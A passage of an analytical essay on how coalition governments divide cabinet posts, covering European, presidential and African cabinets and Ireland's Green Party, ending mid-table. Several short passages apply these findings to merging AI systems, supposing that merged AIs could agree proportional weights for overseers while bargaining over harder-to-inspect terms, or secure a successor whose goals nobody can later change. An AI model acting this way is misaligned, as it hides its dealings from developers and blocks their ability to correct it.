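The European record gives little direct support to the prediction of equal shares, which would mean a weight of 0 on seats. Warwick and Druckman's slope suggests a weight of about 0.8. Under the simple assumptions behind the formula above, a weight that high would require about four blocking factions for every party leadership. Some parties may be that divided. United parties may also divide ministries by seats for reasons outside the model, such as past practice or the number of members who hope for a post.

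A direct test would compare cabinets by how united their parties are. Electoral systems are only a rough guide to party unity, so Cox's finding that ministries follow seats more closely under candidate-centred rules doesn't show that parties with firm control over their members divide ministries equally.

The laboratory games are closer to Cox's assumptions in one respect, because each player is a single person with no factions. In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, one-vote players got about half of the money until their two-vote partners effectively had a second member to pay. That fits the idea that the people inside a party help to produce proportional shares. But players could replace a partner who asked for too much, and nobody earned anything without a deal. The games therefore don't show whether actors without factions would split equally when all of them are indispensable and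 one would do much better than the others if no deal were reached.

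## Bargains struck in front of voters: visible ministries and less visible concessions

Party leaders face pressure from voters as well as from factions, because voters can desert a party that seems to have bargained badly. Martin and Vanberg (2020), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, argue that this is why parties get ministries in proportion to their seats. Most voters can't judge the details of a coalition agreement, but they can easily compare the number of ministries their party got with its size. Leaders therefore make sure the number looks fair, and a party in a strong bargaining position takes its reward in concessions that few voters notice.

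### A simple good and a complex good

In the model, parties A and B divide two goods. The simple good, such as the number of ministries, is easy for outsiders to observe and compare with a standard. The complex good, such as the details of a policy compromise, takes expertise to judge. Each party wants as much support as possible. A well-informed minority of its supporters, such as activists and interest groups, judges the whole deal. The rest notice only the simple good and have a rough idea of how much of it their party ought to get, for example a share equal to its share of the coalition's seats. Many of them abandon the party if it gets less than that, but they hardly reward it for getting more.

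Suppose parties A and B each have half of the coalition's seats, but A has 60% of the bargaining power because it has better alternatives. Each percentage point of the ministries or of the less visible concessions brings a party one point of support, but a party with less than half of the ministries loses 30 points.

| Deal | A's share of ministries | A's share of the complex good | A's support | B's support |
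|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bargaining power | 60% | 60% | 120 | 50 |
| After a trade | 50% | 75% | 125 | 75 |

Both parties gain from the trade because B needs the extra ministries to keep its voters and so values them more than A does. This reasoning depends only on what the parties want, so it applies under any bargaining procedure. The further a party's power exceeds its seat share, the more of the complex good it should receive.

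Voters may also judge a coalition deal by something other than seat share. Supporters of the largest party may expect it to get the prime ministership, and supporters of a green party may care mainly about the environment ministry. Ra'am in Israel could go without ministries and keep its voters' support if they judged it by budgets instead.

### Measuring policy risk

To test the model, Martin and Vanberg chose policy risk as a complex good that they could measure in many countries. Policy risk is the danger that a partner's ministers will pursue policies a party dislikes on issues it cares about. To assess it, a voter would have to know which issues each ministry handles, which party holds that ministry and where all the parties stand.

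Their data cover 5,910 ministerial posts in 308 governments across 16 European democracies. They later re-analysed the same governments with log ratios. They used coded statements from election manifestos to estimate each party's position in six policy areas and how much each area mattered to the party. The areas were the economy and state services, traditional morality, the environment, European and international cooperation, national identity, and military power. They then matched each ministry to the areas it handles and assumed that ministers share their party's position.

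For each ministry in an area, Martin and Vanberg multiplied the area's importance to the party by the distance between the party and the minister, then averaged these scores within the area. Suppose the environment matters 1.5 times as much to a party as the average issue, its partner's position is 2 points away, and two ministries handle the area. If each party holds one, the party's own ministry scores 0 and its partner's scores 1.5 × 2 = 3, for an average of 1.5. If the partner holds both, the average is 3. They added up the averages for the six areas and divided the total by the number of ministries the party's partners hold. The result measures how dangerous those ministries are on average, not how many there are.

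Martin and Vanberg measured a party's bargaining power by its chances of joining some other government. They used a statistical model with nine factors, including party size and policy, to estimate the probability of every government that could have formed. For each party in the actual coalition, they added up the probabilities of all the alternatives that included it, then divided that sum by the total of the sums for all the coalition's parties. A party received too few ministries for its bargaining power if the resulting share exceeds its share of portfolios.

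### The Dutch cabinet of 2012

Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte's second cabinet shows how the measure works. Rutte's party, the liberal VVD, had 52% of the coalition's seats, and the social democratic PvdA had 48%. Each party took seven posts. But parliament leaned to the right, so the VVD had far better prospects of joining another government. Its share of the bargaining power was 64%, and a split in proportion to that power would have given it nine posts and the PvdA five.

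The economy was the most important issue for both parties, and they disagreed about it far more than about anything else. The VVD got five of the eight economic policy posts, including prime minister, economic affairs and health. There are 3,432 ways to give each party seven of the 14 posts, and by Martin and Vanberg's measure, the actual division was among the best 20% for the VVD and the worst 15% for the PvdA.

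However, the PvdA's three economic posts included finance. The measure gives every ministry in a policy area the same weight, so finance counts for no more than housing. The PvdA's deal might look considerably better if ministries were weighted by importance, using expert ratings like those Warwick and Druckman collected.

### Compensation for underpaid parties

Across all 308 governments, portfolio shares followed seat shares with a slope of 0.79, almost exactly what Warwick and Druckman had found. Martin and Vanberg's later analysis, however, shows a weaker link. Parties whose portfolio share fell short of their bargaining power faced less policy risk, and their risk scores fell by about 0.54 for every 10 percentage points of shortfall.

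Martin and Vanberg illustrate the size of this effect with two parties that each hold about half of a cabinet. One party's share of bargaining power is 31 points above its share of ministries, and the other's is 31 points below. The weaker party's predicted risk is about 3.4 points higher, an increase of over 50%. Among parties with half of a cabinet, about a tenth had a share of bargaining power that exceeded their share of ministries by at least 31 points. The effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction in about 90% of governments.

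Part of this pattern could arise without any trade. A party near the political centre has many possible partners, which raises its bargaining power, and it usually disagrees less with its partners, which lowers its policy risk. Martin and Vanberg reduced this problem by controlling for each party's distance from the average position of its coalition. They also repeated the analysis with the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that ignores policy, and got very similar results.

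The estimates can't show whether the compensation is complete, because points of policy risk can't be converted into ministries. A strong party might recover everything it gave up in number of ministries, or only a small part of it.

It is also uncertain whether voters explain the pattern. Martin and Vanberg argue that if leaders thought proportional shares were fair, or chose them as a focal point, a party's shortfall in ministries would not predict its policy risk. But a convention might set only the number of ministries each party gets. Leaders would still have to decide which party gets which ministry, and the party with better alternatives could use its power there even if no voter were watching. The evidence that bargaining power affects which ministries a party gets is much clearer than the evidence on why it has so little effect on how many.

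### What voters know about ministries

The evidence about voters comes mainly from surveys. In *Gamson's Law and voters' perceptions of portfolio allocation*, Lin, Fortunato and colleagues (2017) surveyed voters in four Western European countries about which parties held cabinet ministries. Many seemed to infer how many ministries each party held from the party's size and its role in the government. To work out which party held a particular ministry, they used other cues, such as the ministry's importance, its connection with a party's favourite topics, and which party usually held it, though a significant number simply knew the answer.

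Martin and Vanberg take this as evidence that voters judge deals by proportionality. They add that, in the same research, voters were fairly accurate about parties' shares of seats and ministries, so they would probably notice a disproportionate deal. But a voter who guesses that a party with a third of the seats has a third of the ministries is estimating a fact, and might not mind learning that the true figure was a quarter. Martin and Vanberg left for later work whether parties lose support when they get less than a proportional share.

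Bowler, Gschwend and Indridason found in *Coalition Policy Perceptions* that voters expect larger and more centrist parties to have more influence on policy, but also expect small coalition parties to have more influence than their size suggests. If voters judged ministries in the same way, they would expect small parties to get more than a proportional share, which would fit real cabinets better than strict proportionality does.

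The explanation also fits poorly outside postwar Western Europe. In *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025) examined coalitions in 57 other postwar democracies, in interwar Europe and in Indian states. In all three samples, the prime minister's party received more ministries than its seats would predict. Voters in those places could count ministries too, so either they judged the split by a different standard or leaders had less to fear from them.

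### Promises made before an election

Voters also matter to parties that agree before an election to govern together, because the allies first have to win it. Carroll and Cox (2007), in *The Logic of Gamson’s Law*, argue that such parties promise each other proportional shares of the ministries so that each will campaign hard. Before the Portuguese elections of 1979 and 1980, for example, an alliance known as the AD announced that its parties would campaign together and govern together if they won. After winning, they announced that they would divide the ministries in proportion to seats, and did so.

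A party's campaign brings it more seats, but it also raises the chance that the whole alliance will win a majority. Its partners share that second benefit without paying for it, so each party has a reason to do too little. In Carroll and Cox's model, allies can correct this by agreeing on a rule for dividing the ministries:

portfolio share = α × seat share + (1 − α) × share by bargaining power

The parties choose α, a number between 0 and 1, before the campaign. At 0 they divide ministries by bargaining power alone, and at 1 they follow Gamson's law.

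Carroll and Cox work through an example in which two equal allies face one large rival. The allies' chance of a majority rises with their total effort and falls with the rival's. Each extra unit of effort carries a larger penalty than the one before. The payoff in the last column is an ally's expected share of all ministries minus the total penalty for its effort.

| α | Effort of each ally | Effort of the rival | Allies' chance of a majority | Payoff to each ally |
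|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 59% | 0.248 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 69% | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 72% | 0.254 |

If α is 0, the allies split the ministries evenly however many seats each wins. Each therefore gets only half of what its effort adds to their joint prospects, and works half as hard as the rival. With a higher α, a party that campaigns harder also gets a larger share of the cabinet. Since the allies are equally strong, neither ends up with more than half on average, but competing with each other makes both work harder and improves their chance of governing. The best value of α is about 0.9, and full proportionality is almost as good.

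The example assumes that everything an ally does in the campaign hurts the rival. But allies also take votes from each other, and Carroll and Cox acknowledge that this would reduce the benefit. A proportional rule might even encourage allies to compete for each other's votes.

The model also assumes that parties can make binding promises. Carroll and Cox justify this by noting that parties exchange votes constantly, so one that broke its word over ministries would lose future deals. The same reasoning explains why a pact's members might give ministries to a partner whose seats turn out to be unnecessary, which standard bargaining models do not predict.

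### Coalitions with and without a pact

If Carroll and Cox are right, seats should matter more, and voting weight less, in coalitions that parties agreed on before the election. They tested this on 144 parties in 47 majority governments from 27 countries between 1997 and 2005, and on 683 parties in majority governments in 14 Western European countries between 1945 and 2000. They counted a coalition as a pact if its members had publicly committed to governing together, published a comprehensive joint platform, or combined a joint policy statement with either joint lists or an agreement to withdraw candidates in each other's favour.

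The next table shows how many percentage points a party's share of portfolios rose for each additional point in its share of the coalition's seats or voting weight.

| Sample | Type of coalition | Effect of seats | Effect of voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries, 1997–2005 | No known pact | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 27 countries, 1997–2005 | Pact | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Western Europe, 1945–2000 | No known pact | 0.64 | 0.25 |
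| Western Europe, 1945–2000 | Pact | 1.17 | −0.16 |

In both samples, the results for pacts were statistically indistinguishable from exact proportionality, with no small-party bonus. Neither voting weight nor being the formateur had a significant positive effect in pacts, but voting weight clearly mattered in the other coalitions.

Suppose the small pivotal party with 10 seats in the 45-45-10 parliament governs with a large party, the formateur, and they divide 22 ministries. By the estimates from the 27 countries, the small party would get about six and a half ministries without a pact and about four and a half with one. In return, a pact guarantees it a place in government if the allies win, whereas without one the two large parties could govern together and leave it out.

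Only 38 parties in the first sample and 40 in the second belonged to a pact, so these estimates rest on few cases. Carroll and Cox also dropped one party from each government, a method that Martin and Vanberg later criticised. Countries with many pacts might also differ in other ways, such as their electoral systems, so Carroll and Cox compared governments within France, Germany and Italy. In all three, ministries followed seats more closely after a pact, although the Italian result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

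Another problem arises when parties run joint lists or withdraw candidates for each other, because they then bargain over seats as well as ministries. A party in a strong position could demand more winnable seats, and a proportional division of ministries would then reward its bargaining power without appearing to. The division would still be proportional, but it would be weaker evidence of the need to motivate campaigners.

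Pacts also can't explain most of Gamson's law unless many are secret. In the Western European sample, 94% of parties governed without a known pact, yet seats still had two and a half times the effect of voting weight. Carroll and Cox think some of these governments probably rested on pacts the parties had not clearly announced, but it is hard to check how many did.

Voters' expectations don't obviously explain why pacts make a difference, since voters can count ministries after any election. But the two accounts are compatible. Allies may promise proportional shares to motivate one another, and parties that negotiate after the election may choose them partly because of how they look to voters.

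### A merger without voters

Merged AI systems would have no voters to impress. On Martin and Vanberg's account, their shares should then more closely match their bargaining power, because a strong member would have no reason to accept a proportional share and take its reward in less visible concessions. Without voters to impress in the Dutch case, the VVD would have taken about nine posts instead of seven, and the PvdA would probably have got a better selection of posts for its five.

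A weak AI with a tenth of the resources might get more than the merger weight of 0.15 to 0.17 inferred from European cabinets if the merger needed its consent and it had attractive alternatives, because its bargaining power could then be well above a tenth. It might get less if the others could easily do without it.

This prediction would fail if proportional shares are just a convention, because a convention can survive without an audience. A merger might also have an audience other than voters, such as developers or governments that had to approve it. If they checked only whether merger weights matched resources, the systems could agree on proportional weights and bargain over something harder to inspect, such as the scale on which they measure each utility function.

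Carroll and Cox's explanation depends on the members still having work to do after they make the deal. In the merger that Dai described, the members transfer everything to a successor, which then does all the work. A promise of proportional weights would therefore motivate nobody, so the weights should again follow bargaining power.

But suppose two systems with 90 and 10 units of resources agree now to merge in a year. If they fix the weight of the weak AI's goals at 0.15, any resources it gains before the merger will go to a successor that gives the strong AI's goals a weight of 0.85. If weights instead follow contributions, the weak AI can raise its weight from 0.10 to 20/110, or about 0.18, by doubling its resources while the strong AI's stay the same. This gives it a better reason to gain resources, but it starts without the small-party bonus.

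Such an agreement would also be harder to enforce than a pact between parties, which keep their promises because they will need each other's votes again. Systems that merge completely would have no future deals with each other to protect, so they would need another safeguard, such as the trusted third party that Dai suggested.

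## African and presidential cabinets: sharing when one leader dominates

Presidents and autocrats share cabinet posts with their partners, though they usually keep more than a prime minister would. A prime minister who treats a coalition partner badly can lose a vote of no confidence, but most presidents serve a fixed term whatever their partners think, and an autocrat may stay until death or a coup. That these leaders still share suggests that partners' power to vote a government out is not the only reason for proportional shares.

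### Fifteen African countries

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), in *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, studied the cabinets of 15 countries from independence to 2004, including Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Many of these governments were dictatorships or one-party states, where seats in parliament are a poor measure of bargaining strength. The economists therefore sorted ministers by ethnic group instead of party and compared each group's share of the cabinet with its share of the population. They chose the cabinet because its full membership is public and because they consider it informative about how a country shares power.

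Ruling coalitions were broad, and groups held posts roughly in proportion to their share of the population, even in the most powerful ministries. According to *Supplement to “How Is Power Shared in Africa?”* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2015), groups without a minister made up 23% of the population on average. Their share was 8% in Guinea and 9% in Kenya, but 43% in Tanzania and 50% in Liberia.

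Cabinet posts match population less closely than ministries match seats in Western Europe. The supplement reports an average of 16.7 on a standard index of disproportionality. A cabinet would score 16.7 if one group's share of the posts were 16.7 percentage points above its share of the population, another's were 16.7 points below, and the rest matched. A two-party European coalition that gave 17% of its ministries to a party with 10% of its seats would score only 7.

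The leader's own group does better than the others. Quartz's *African governments are surprisingly ethnically inclusive but that's never stopped coups* puts this premium at about two extra posts in a cabinet of 25, or 8% of the total. The premium is much larger for top posts. In the supplement's estimates, a group's share of these rises by an average of 30 percentage points when one of its members becomes leader, with estimates ranging from 15 in Tanzania to 57 in Liberia. Top posts are few, so each one changes a group's share considerably, and part of the premium is automatic if the leader's own office is counted. Even so, a count of ministers probably understates how much the leader's group keeps.

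### Buying off coups and revolts

Francois and colleagues explain these shares by two threats to the leader. Groups outside the government may start a revolution, and the model assumes that its chance of success equals those groups' share of the population. People inside the government may stage a coup. The leader therefore recruits politicians from enough groups that a revolution is not worth attempting, then gives each group enough posts to keep its politicians loyal.

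The price of loyalty depends on what a plotter could gain. Write x for the posts that each politician in a partner group receives and y for what each would receive if one of their own group were leader. F is the personal benefit of being leader, and γ (gamma) is the chance that a coup succeeds. A failed plotter gets nothing until the next change of leader. The least a leader can pay is then

x = γ × (y + F)

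Suppose a country has 100 politicians in three groups of 50, 30 and 20, and the leader needs the support of all three to be safe from revolution. There are 40 posts to divide, half of all coups succeed, and the personal benefit of leading is worth a fifth of a post. The example, like the model, allows fractions of a post.

| Politicians in the group | Posts as a partner | Posts when it has the leader | Posts per politician as a partner |
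|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 11 | 16 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 9 | 14 | 0.45 |

In the middle group, each politician has 11/30 of a post, or 0.37. After a successful coup, each would have 16/30, or 0.53, and the new leader would gain another 0.20, for a total of 0.73. Half of that is 0.37, the same as each politician already has, so a coup is not quite worth the risk.

Larger groups get more posts in total but fewer per head, because a larger group that seized power would have to spread the gains over more people. The leader's group gets five extra posts, whichever group it is. In the model, both results hold generally for groups that every leader includes.

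For those groups, the number of posts equals a constant (5 posts in the example) plus a slope (0.2) times the group's size. Warwick and Druckman's line for European parties has the same form, so fear of a coup can produce a small-group bonus even without voters or a parliament.

The slope comes entirely from F, the personal benefit of leading. If F were zero, each partner in the example would get 10 posts regardless of its size, and the leader's group would get 20. With a positive F, each additional politician is another possible plotter, who must gain more from staying loyal than from rebelling. In Cox's model of European parties, a large party's share also depends on how many people inside it could bring the government down.

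### Groups that nobody fears

Small groups get the bonus only if the leader needs them. Since large groups accept less per member, every leader recruits them first and stops once the remaining outsiders are too few to be dangerous. In the model, the smallest groups enter the government only when one of their own members leads it. A group just large enough to be needed gets the most per member, while a slightly smaller one may get nothing.

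In the model, groups are thus excluded because they are weak. But some of the same groups would be excluded simply because posts can't be divided, since a group with 1% of the population would be due only a quarter of a post in a cabinet of 25. The average of 23% left out therefore does not directly measure how many people leaders considered harmless.

It is also hard to tell whether population matters because large groups can rebel or for some other reason. Large groups can deliver more votes where there are elections, and a leader might include them out of custom. The basic model assumes that only the total number of rebels affects a revolution's chances. In the supplement, Francois and colleagues relaxed this by allowing many small groups to be more or less effective than one large group of the same total size. Their estimates for the 15 countries stayed fairly close to the original assumption.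 But a group can be dangerous for reasons other than its size, such as its share of army officers.

The estimated slopes for top posts vary widely between countries. The median is 0.56, but the slopes are above 1.4 in Uganda and Gabon and negative in Liberia and the Republic of Congo, where larger partner groups got fewer top posts than smaller ones.

In a 1956 referendum, the people of British Togoland voted to join the Gold Coast, now Ghana. If they had joined Togo instead, the Ewe, Togo's largest group, would have grown from 22% to 27.3% of its population. Francois and colleagues use their fitted model to calculate that the Ewe's cabinet share would have risen from 23.5% to 27.4%, about 0.74 points for each extra point of population. That is near the slopes for European parties, but it is a prediction, not an observed change.

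A leader may also value a partner because it would otherwise join a rival alliance. *Democratic Subversion* examines presidential elections in 35 sub-Saharan African countries between 1990 and 2016. It argues that a president who gives offices to opposition politicians benefits mainly by keeping the opposition divided, and only secondarily, if at all, by gaining their supporters' votes. Politicians who hope for a post have a reason to keep their own parties instead of uniting behind one challenger. A small party could therefore get a post for staying separate, even if it adds almost nothing to the president's strength.

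### What a post is worth under an autocrat

An autocrat can give out ministries and still keep the important decisions. The most direct evidence against this explanation is that groups' shares of the powerful ministries also roughly matched their shares of the population. The large premium that leaders' own groups received in those ministries supports the explanation, since leaders evidently wanted more of those posts for their own groups.

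Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, assume that experienced ministers are worth more to an autocrat but are also more dangerous, because their capacity to stage a coup grows with time in office. If so, senior posts carry some power, since a leader would have no reason to fear ministers with empty titles. The leader would also have a reason to dismiss ministers as they become useful, so a group might keep its share of the cabinet while its ministers never stay long enough to gain much influence.

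Ordinary members of a group may gain less from its posts than its politicians do. In the supplement, Francois and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution to work out how a minister and the minister's supporters would divide the value of a post. V is the value of the patronage, such as jobs and contracts, that the minister controls. U is the additional value to supporters of having someone from their own group run the ministry, for example because their children find it easier to get into good schools. φ (phi) is the fraction of U they would still get if another group ran it. The minister then keeps this fraction of V:

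1/2 + (1 − φ) × U / (2V)

If supporters are served equally well by any minister, φ is 1 and the two sides split V evenly. If supporters get nothing from other groups' ministers and U is half of V, the minister keeps three quarters of V. Supporters accept less in the second case because losing the post to another group would hurt them more. By this reasoning, politicians benefit from ethnic tension, and a group with its full share of ministers may receive little of the money.

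This part of the model is theoretical, and the cabinet data don't record what each minister decided or spent. Shares of posts are better evidence of whom a leader wanted to keep loyal than of how much each group influenced policy.

### Presidents who govern with other parties

Presidents in competitive systems are easier to compare with European prime ministers because their coalition partners are parties with seats. Chaisty and Power (2024), in *Gamson going global?*, collected data on coalition governments in 97 countries between 1966 and 2019, recording each country's cabinet every July. After excluding single-party governments, less competitive regimes and about 400 cases with incomplete data, they had 1,551 country-years.

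Research on cabinets has compared parliamentary systems with two other kinds of constitution. In a presidential system, voters elect the president separately, and parliament can't normally remove the president over a political disagreement. A semi-presidential system, such as France's, has both an elected president and a prime minister who needs parliament's confidence.

| | Parliamentary | Semi-presidential | Presidential |
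|---|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 697 | 478 | 376 |
| Correlation between the formateur party's seat share and portfolio share | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Cases in which that party got more than its seat share | 36% | 44% | 82% |

The correlations for semi-presidential and presidential systems are almost the same, although presidents' parties were nearly twice as likely to be over-represented. A high correlation doesn't require equal shares, so the last row is better evidence of a president's bonus. But that row includes a cabinet once for each year it lasts, so long-lived coalitions affect the result more than short ones.

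Even the parliamentary correlation is well below the 0.926 that Browne and Franklin found in Western Europe. It is 0.86 for European parliamentary systems and 0.76 for those in Asia and the Pacific. Part of the gap may exist because Chaisty and Power correlated only the formateurs' shares, which vary less than the shares of all parties. The correlation for parliamentary systems in sub-Saharan Africa is slightly negative, but it is based on only 28 country-years.

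For coalitions as a whole, Chaisty and Power used a score that runs from 0 to 1:

proportionality = 1 − 1/2 × the sum of the differences between parties' seat shares and portfolio shares

The formula ignores whether each difference is positive or negative. If two parties bring 60% and 40% of the seats and get 80% and 20% of the ministries, both differences are 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A fifth of the ministries would have to move from the first party to the second to make the division proportional.

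Semi-presidential systems scored 0.06 lower than parliamentary ones on average, and presidential systems scored 0.23 lower. In a cabinet of 20, a gap of 0.23 is four or five ministries. The president's party doesn't necessarily get all of them, because presidents often appoint experts who belong to no party. These experts bring no seats, so appointing them also lowers the score.

Presidents keep better ministries as well as more of them. Chaisty and Power found that in defence, foreign affairs, the interior and finance, the formateur's side did about 15 percentage points better relative to its seats under presidential constitutions than under parliamentary ones. Large parties in Western Europe also tend to get the more valuable ministries, but they don't get more ministries than their share of seats would give them.

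### What the president's bonus depends on

The most obvious explanation is the vote of no confidence. Golder and Thomas (2014), in *Portfolio allocation and the vote of no confidence*, tested it in France, where parliament can remove the national government but regional councils have no equivalent vote. They found that large formateur parties did better when their partners couldn't vote them out. Comparing governments within one country removes many of the differences in history and custom between countries, but national and regional governments still differ in other ways, including how much power there is to divide.

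Ariotti and Golder (2017), in *Partisan Portfolio Allocation in African Democracies*, found that parties in African coalitions between 1990 and 2014 received ministries roughly in proportion to their size. But formateurs did better than in Europe, and their bonus was larger under presidents than in parliamentary democracies.

The possibility of a vote of no confidence doesn't fully explain how governments divide ministries, because semi-presidential governments also face one and still divide them less proportionally than parliamentary governments do. It also doesn't explain the bonus that Bormann and colleagues found for prime ministers' parties outside postwar Western Europe.

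A president's need for votes in parliament may matter too. Research that Chaisty and Power cite finds that presidents with greater legislative powers, who depend less on other parties to pass laws, get a larger bonus. It also finds that parties more interested in local favours than in policy settle for less and are easy for a president to replace.

Chaisty and Power expected cohesive, well-organised parties to bargain better everywhere. In parliamentary systems, stronger party organisation was associated with more proportional cabinets, even among countries in the same region with similar levels of democracy. In presidential systems, neither party organisation nor parliament's powers to scrutinise the government or confirm ministers made a detectable difference. A disciplined party can threaten a prime minister's job by withdrawing its support, but a president can stay in office without it.

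### Seats, numbers and the capacity to rebel

Each setting rewards a different resource, and the reward depends on what a dissatisfied partner could do.

| Setting | What a partner brings | What it can threaten | Who usually gets extra posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European parliaments | Seats | To bring down the government | Small parties |
| Presidential systems | Seats | To block the president's laws | The president's party |
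| African cabinets from independence to 2004 | The loyalty of its ethnic group | A coup or revolt | The leader's group |

The same number of seats gives a party less bargaining power under a president than under a prime minister because withdrawing their support does less damage. Population has no formal role in forming an African cabinet, but it may affect the leader's chance of surviving a revolt. The two sides can count seats but can only estimate a group's capacity to rebel, so a leader who wrongly thinks a group is harmless may leave it out and then face a coup or civil war.

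In a merger of AI systems, a strong AI with nine tenths of the resources might resemble such a leader. If it took a premium of 8 percentage points, as African leaders' groups do on average, entirely from a weak AI with the other tenth, the weak AI's main goal would have a merger weight of 0.02. A preference that makes up 5% of the strong AI's utility function would have a weight of 0.049, more than twice as much. This case is harsher than the African one, because an African leader takes the premium from several groups and needs most of them to stay loyal.

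A weak AI that could do serious damage might get far more weight for its goals, but its threat would have to last beyond the deal. An African leader keeps giving posts to a partner group because that group could plot again next year. An AI that hands all its resources to a successor can't threaten anyone afterwards, so the weight it gained through its threat would be safe only if nobody could later change the successor's goals.

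## Ireland's Green Party, 2020 to 2025: from ministries to policy

A small party can get its full share of ministries and still achieve little of what it wanted them for. Ireland's Green Party, which governed with two much larger parties from June 2020 to January 2025, is a good case for examining ministries and policy results separately. Its main aim was to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and laws and spending plans show fairly clearly how far its partners went along with that.

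In the February 2020 election, the Greens rose from 2 seats to 12 in the Dáil, the 160-seat lower house of the Irish parliament. The two established centre-right parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, had 72 seats between them. According to the Centre on Constitutional Change, these old rivals agreed in April on a framework for governing together, then looked for a smaller party to secure their majority. Labour and the Social Democrats both refused, so the Greens were pivotal and hard to replace.

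Green leaders needed two thirds of the party's voting members to approve any coalition deal, as The Journal's *Green Party will enter coalition talks with Fine Gael and Fianna Fáil* (2020) reports. According to The Journal, 76% voted in favour, so ten points less support would have prevented the coalition. The Greens were not a unitary actor in this respect, and the risk that members would reject a deal probably helped their negotiators.

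### Three ministers out of fifteen

The table compares each party's number of ministers, including the prime minister, with an exactly proportional division and with the curve Martin and Vanberg fitted to Western European cabinets. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael were nearly equal in size and got six ministers each.

| Party | Seats | Share of coalition's seats | Proportional share of 15 ministers | Prediction of the curve | Ministers received |
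|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael | 72 | 86% | 12.9 | 12.2 | 12 |
| Green Party | 12 | 14% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3 |

The Greens' bonus of about one minister was normal for a party of their size. Some ministers ran two departments, and the Greens held four of the 18 departments in the official list, *Thirty-Third Dáil* (2023), from the Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister). Their leader, Eamon Ryan, took both transport and the department for environment, climate and communications. Catherine Martin took culture, tourism, sport and media, and Roderic O'Gorman took children, equality and integration. All three kept these departments when the prime ministership passed from Fianna Fáil to Fine Gael in December 2022.

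As is usual, the Greens' best-known demands fell within the departments their minister, Ryan, was given. Bäck, Debus and Dumont (2011) found in *Who Gets What in Coalition Governments?* that parties in postwar Western Europe were more likely to get the ministries whose subjects they emphasised in their manifestos. This may be because a party insists on those ministries, or because its partners care less about them and give them up easily. But the Greens did not get every department that mattered to their aim. Fianna Fáil kept agriculture, where the Greens later had only a junior minister, and the two larger parties kept finance and public expenditure.

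### What the Greens obtained

One of the party's main demands was that Ireland cut its emissions by an average of 7% a year, BreakingNews.ie reports. Its partners agreed. The government treated this as equivalent to a 51% cut between 2021 and 2030, according to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2020). This is about right, since ten successive cuts of 7% reduce emissions by about 52% (1 − 0.93^10).

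In July 2021 the target became law. The Department of the Environment, Climate and Communications' *Ireland's ambitious Climate Act signed into law* (2021) describes a legally binding path to cutting emissions 51% from their 2018 level by the end of the decade and reaching net zero by 2050. Under the act, an advisory council proposes carbon budgets, which limit the country's total emissions over five years, and the government divides each budget among sectors of the economy.

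The Greens also won commitments on transport. The new government promised to spend twice as much on new public transport infrastructure as on new roads, and to spend €360 million a year on walking and cycling, equal to 20% of the 2020 transport capital budget. Dublin Cycling Campaign's *What's in the Programme for Government for Cycling?* roughly estimates that walking and cycling had been getting 2%, so the promise meant about a tenfold increase.

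Ryan later said in a Government of Ireland statement that the revised national development plan kept both promises. That is good evidence that the commitments survived the first years of government, but it does not show that the money was spent.

### Where the gains were limited

The two-to-one ratio applied only to new construction and did not affect maintenance budgets for existing roads, as eolas Magazine explains. The wording quoted in an Irish Farmers Journal column also limited the commitment to the government's lifetime, so later governments were free to drop it. The Greens' partners protected their own priorities in the same deal. The Journal lists a promise not to raise income tax rates alongside the transport commitments.

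The climate act was a larger gain, but it left the hardest decisions for later. Parliament adopted the first carbon budgets in April 2022. In July the government approved emissions ceilings for every sector except land use and forestry, whose ceiling it postponed (Oireachtas, 2023). This is the clearest case of a Green aim being diluted. Land use is a sensitive subject for farmers, but the government may also have had technical reasons for the delay.

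Some critics thought the carbon budgets themselves were too weak. The opposition member Thomas Gould asked in a written question (Oireachtas, *Climate Change Policy*, 2021) whether the minister's department had known beforehand that the budget would fall short of UN recommendations.

It is also uncertain how much of this the Greens caused. Ireland already had climate commitments to the European Union and under international agreements, so a government without the Greens would probably have passed some climate legislation. The increase in money for walking and cycling is easier to credit to them, because they had specifically demanded it and it was a sharp change from earlier spending.

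In the election of November 2024 the Greens lost 11 of their 12 seats. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael formed the next government in January 2025 with the help of independents. Voters often punish junior coalition partners more than senior ones, and they had already punished the Greens severely in 2011, after the party's first period in office. It is unclear from the 2024 result how many voters left because the Greens had compromised too much and how many left because they disliked what the party had achieved. Either way, the party lost the power to defend its gains. The climate act remains law unless parliament changes it, but the spending ratio depended on the previous government.

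### How many promises junior partners keep

One case can't establish how often ministries lead to policy. A broader measure is the share of a party's election pledges that the government carries out. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Most pledges by governing parties were at least partly fulfilled, but parties that governed alone fulfilled a larger share than parties in coalitions.

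An earlier version of the research, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), gives more detail on coalitions. The researchers counted only statements specific enough to test, so a promise to show respect for families did not qualify. They compared pledges by the prime minister's party with those by its junior partners. Thomson and Costello (2015), in *Governing together in good and bad times*, did the same for Irish governments between 1977 and 2011.

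Suppose a junior partner has a 50% chance of at least partly fulfilling a pledge. The table shows, under each of the two sets of estimates, what the chance would be for an otherwise similar pledge if one circumstance were different.

| What changes | Coalitions in six countries | Irish coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister's party made the pledge | 61% | 64% |
| Another governing party made a similar pledge | 66% | 67% |
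| The party holds the relevant ministry | 53% | 53% |

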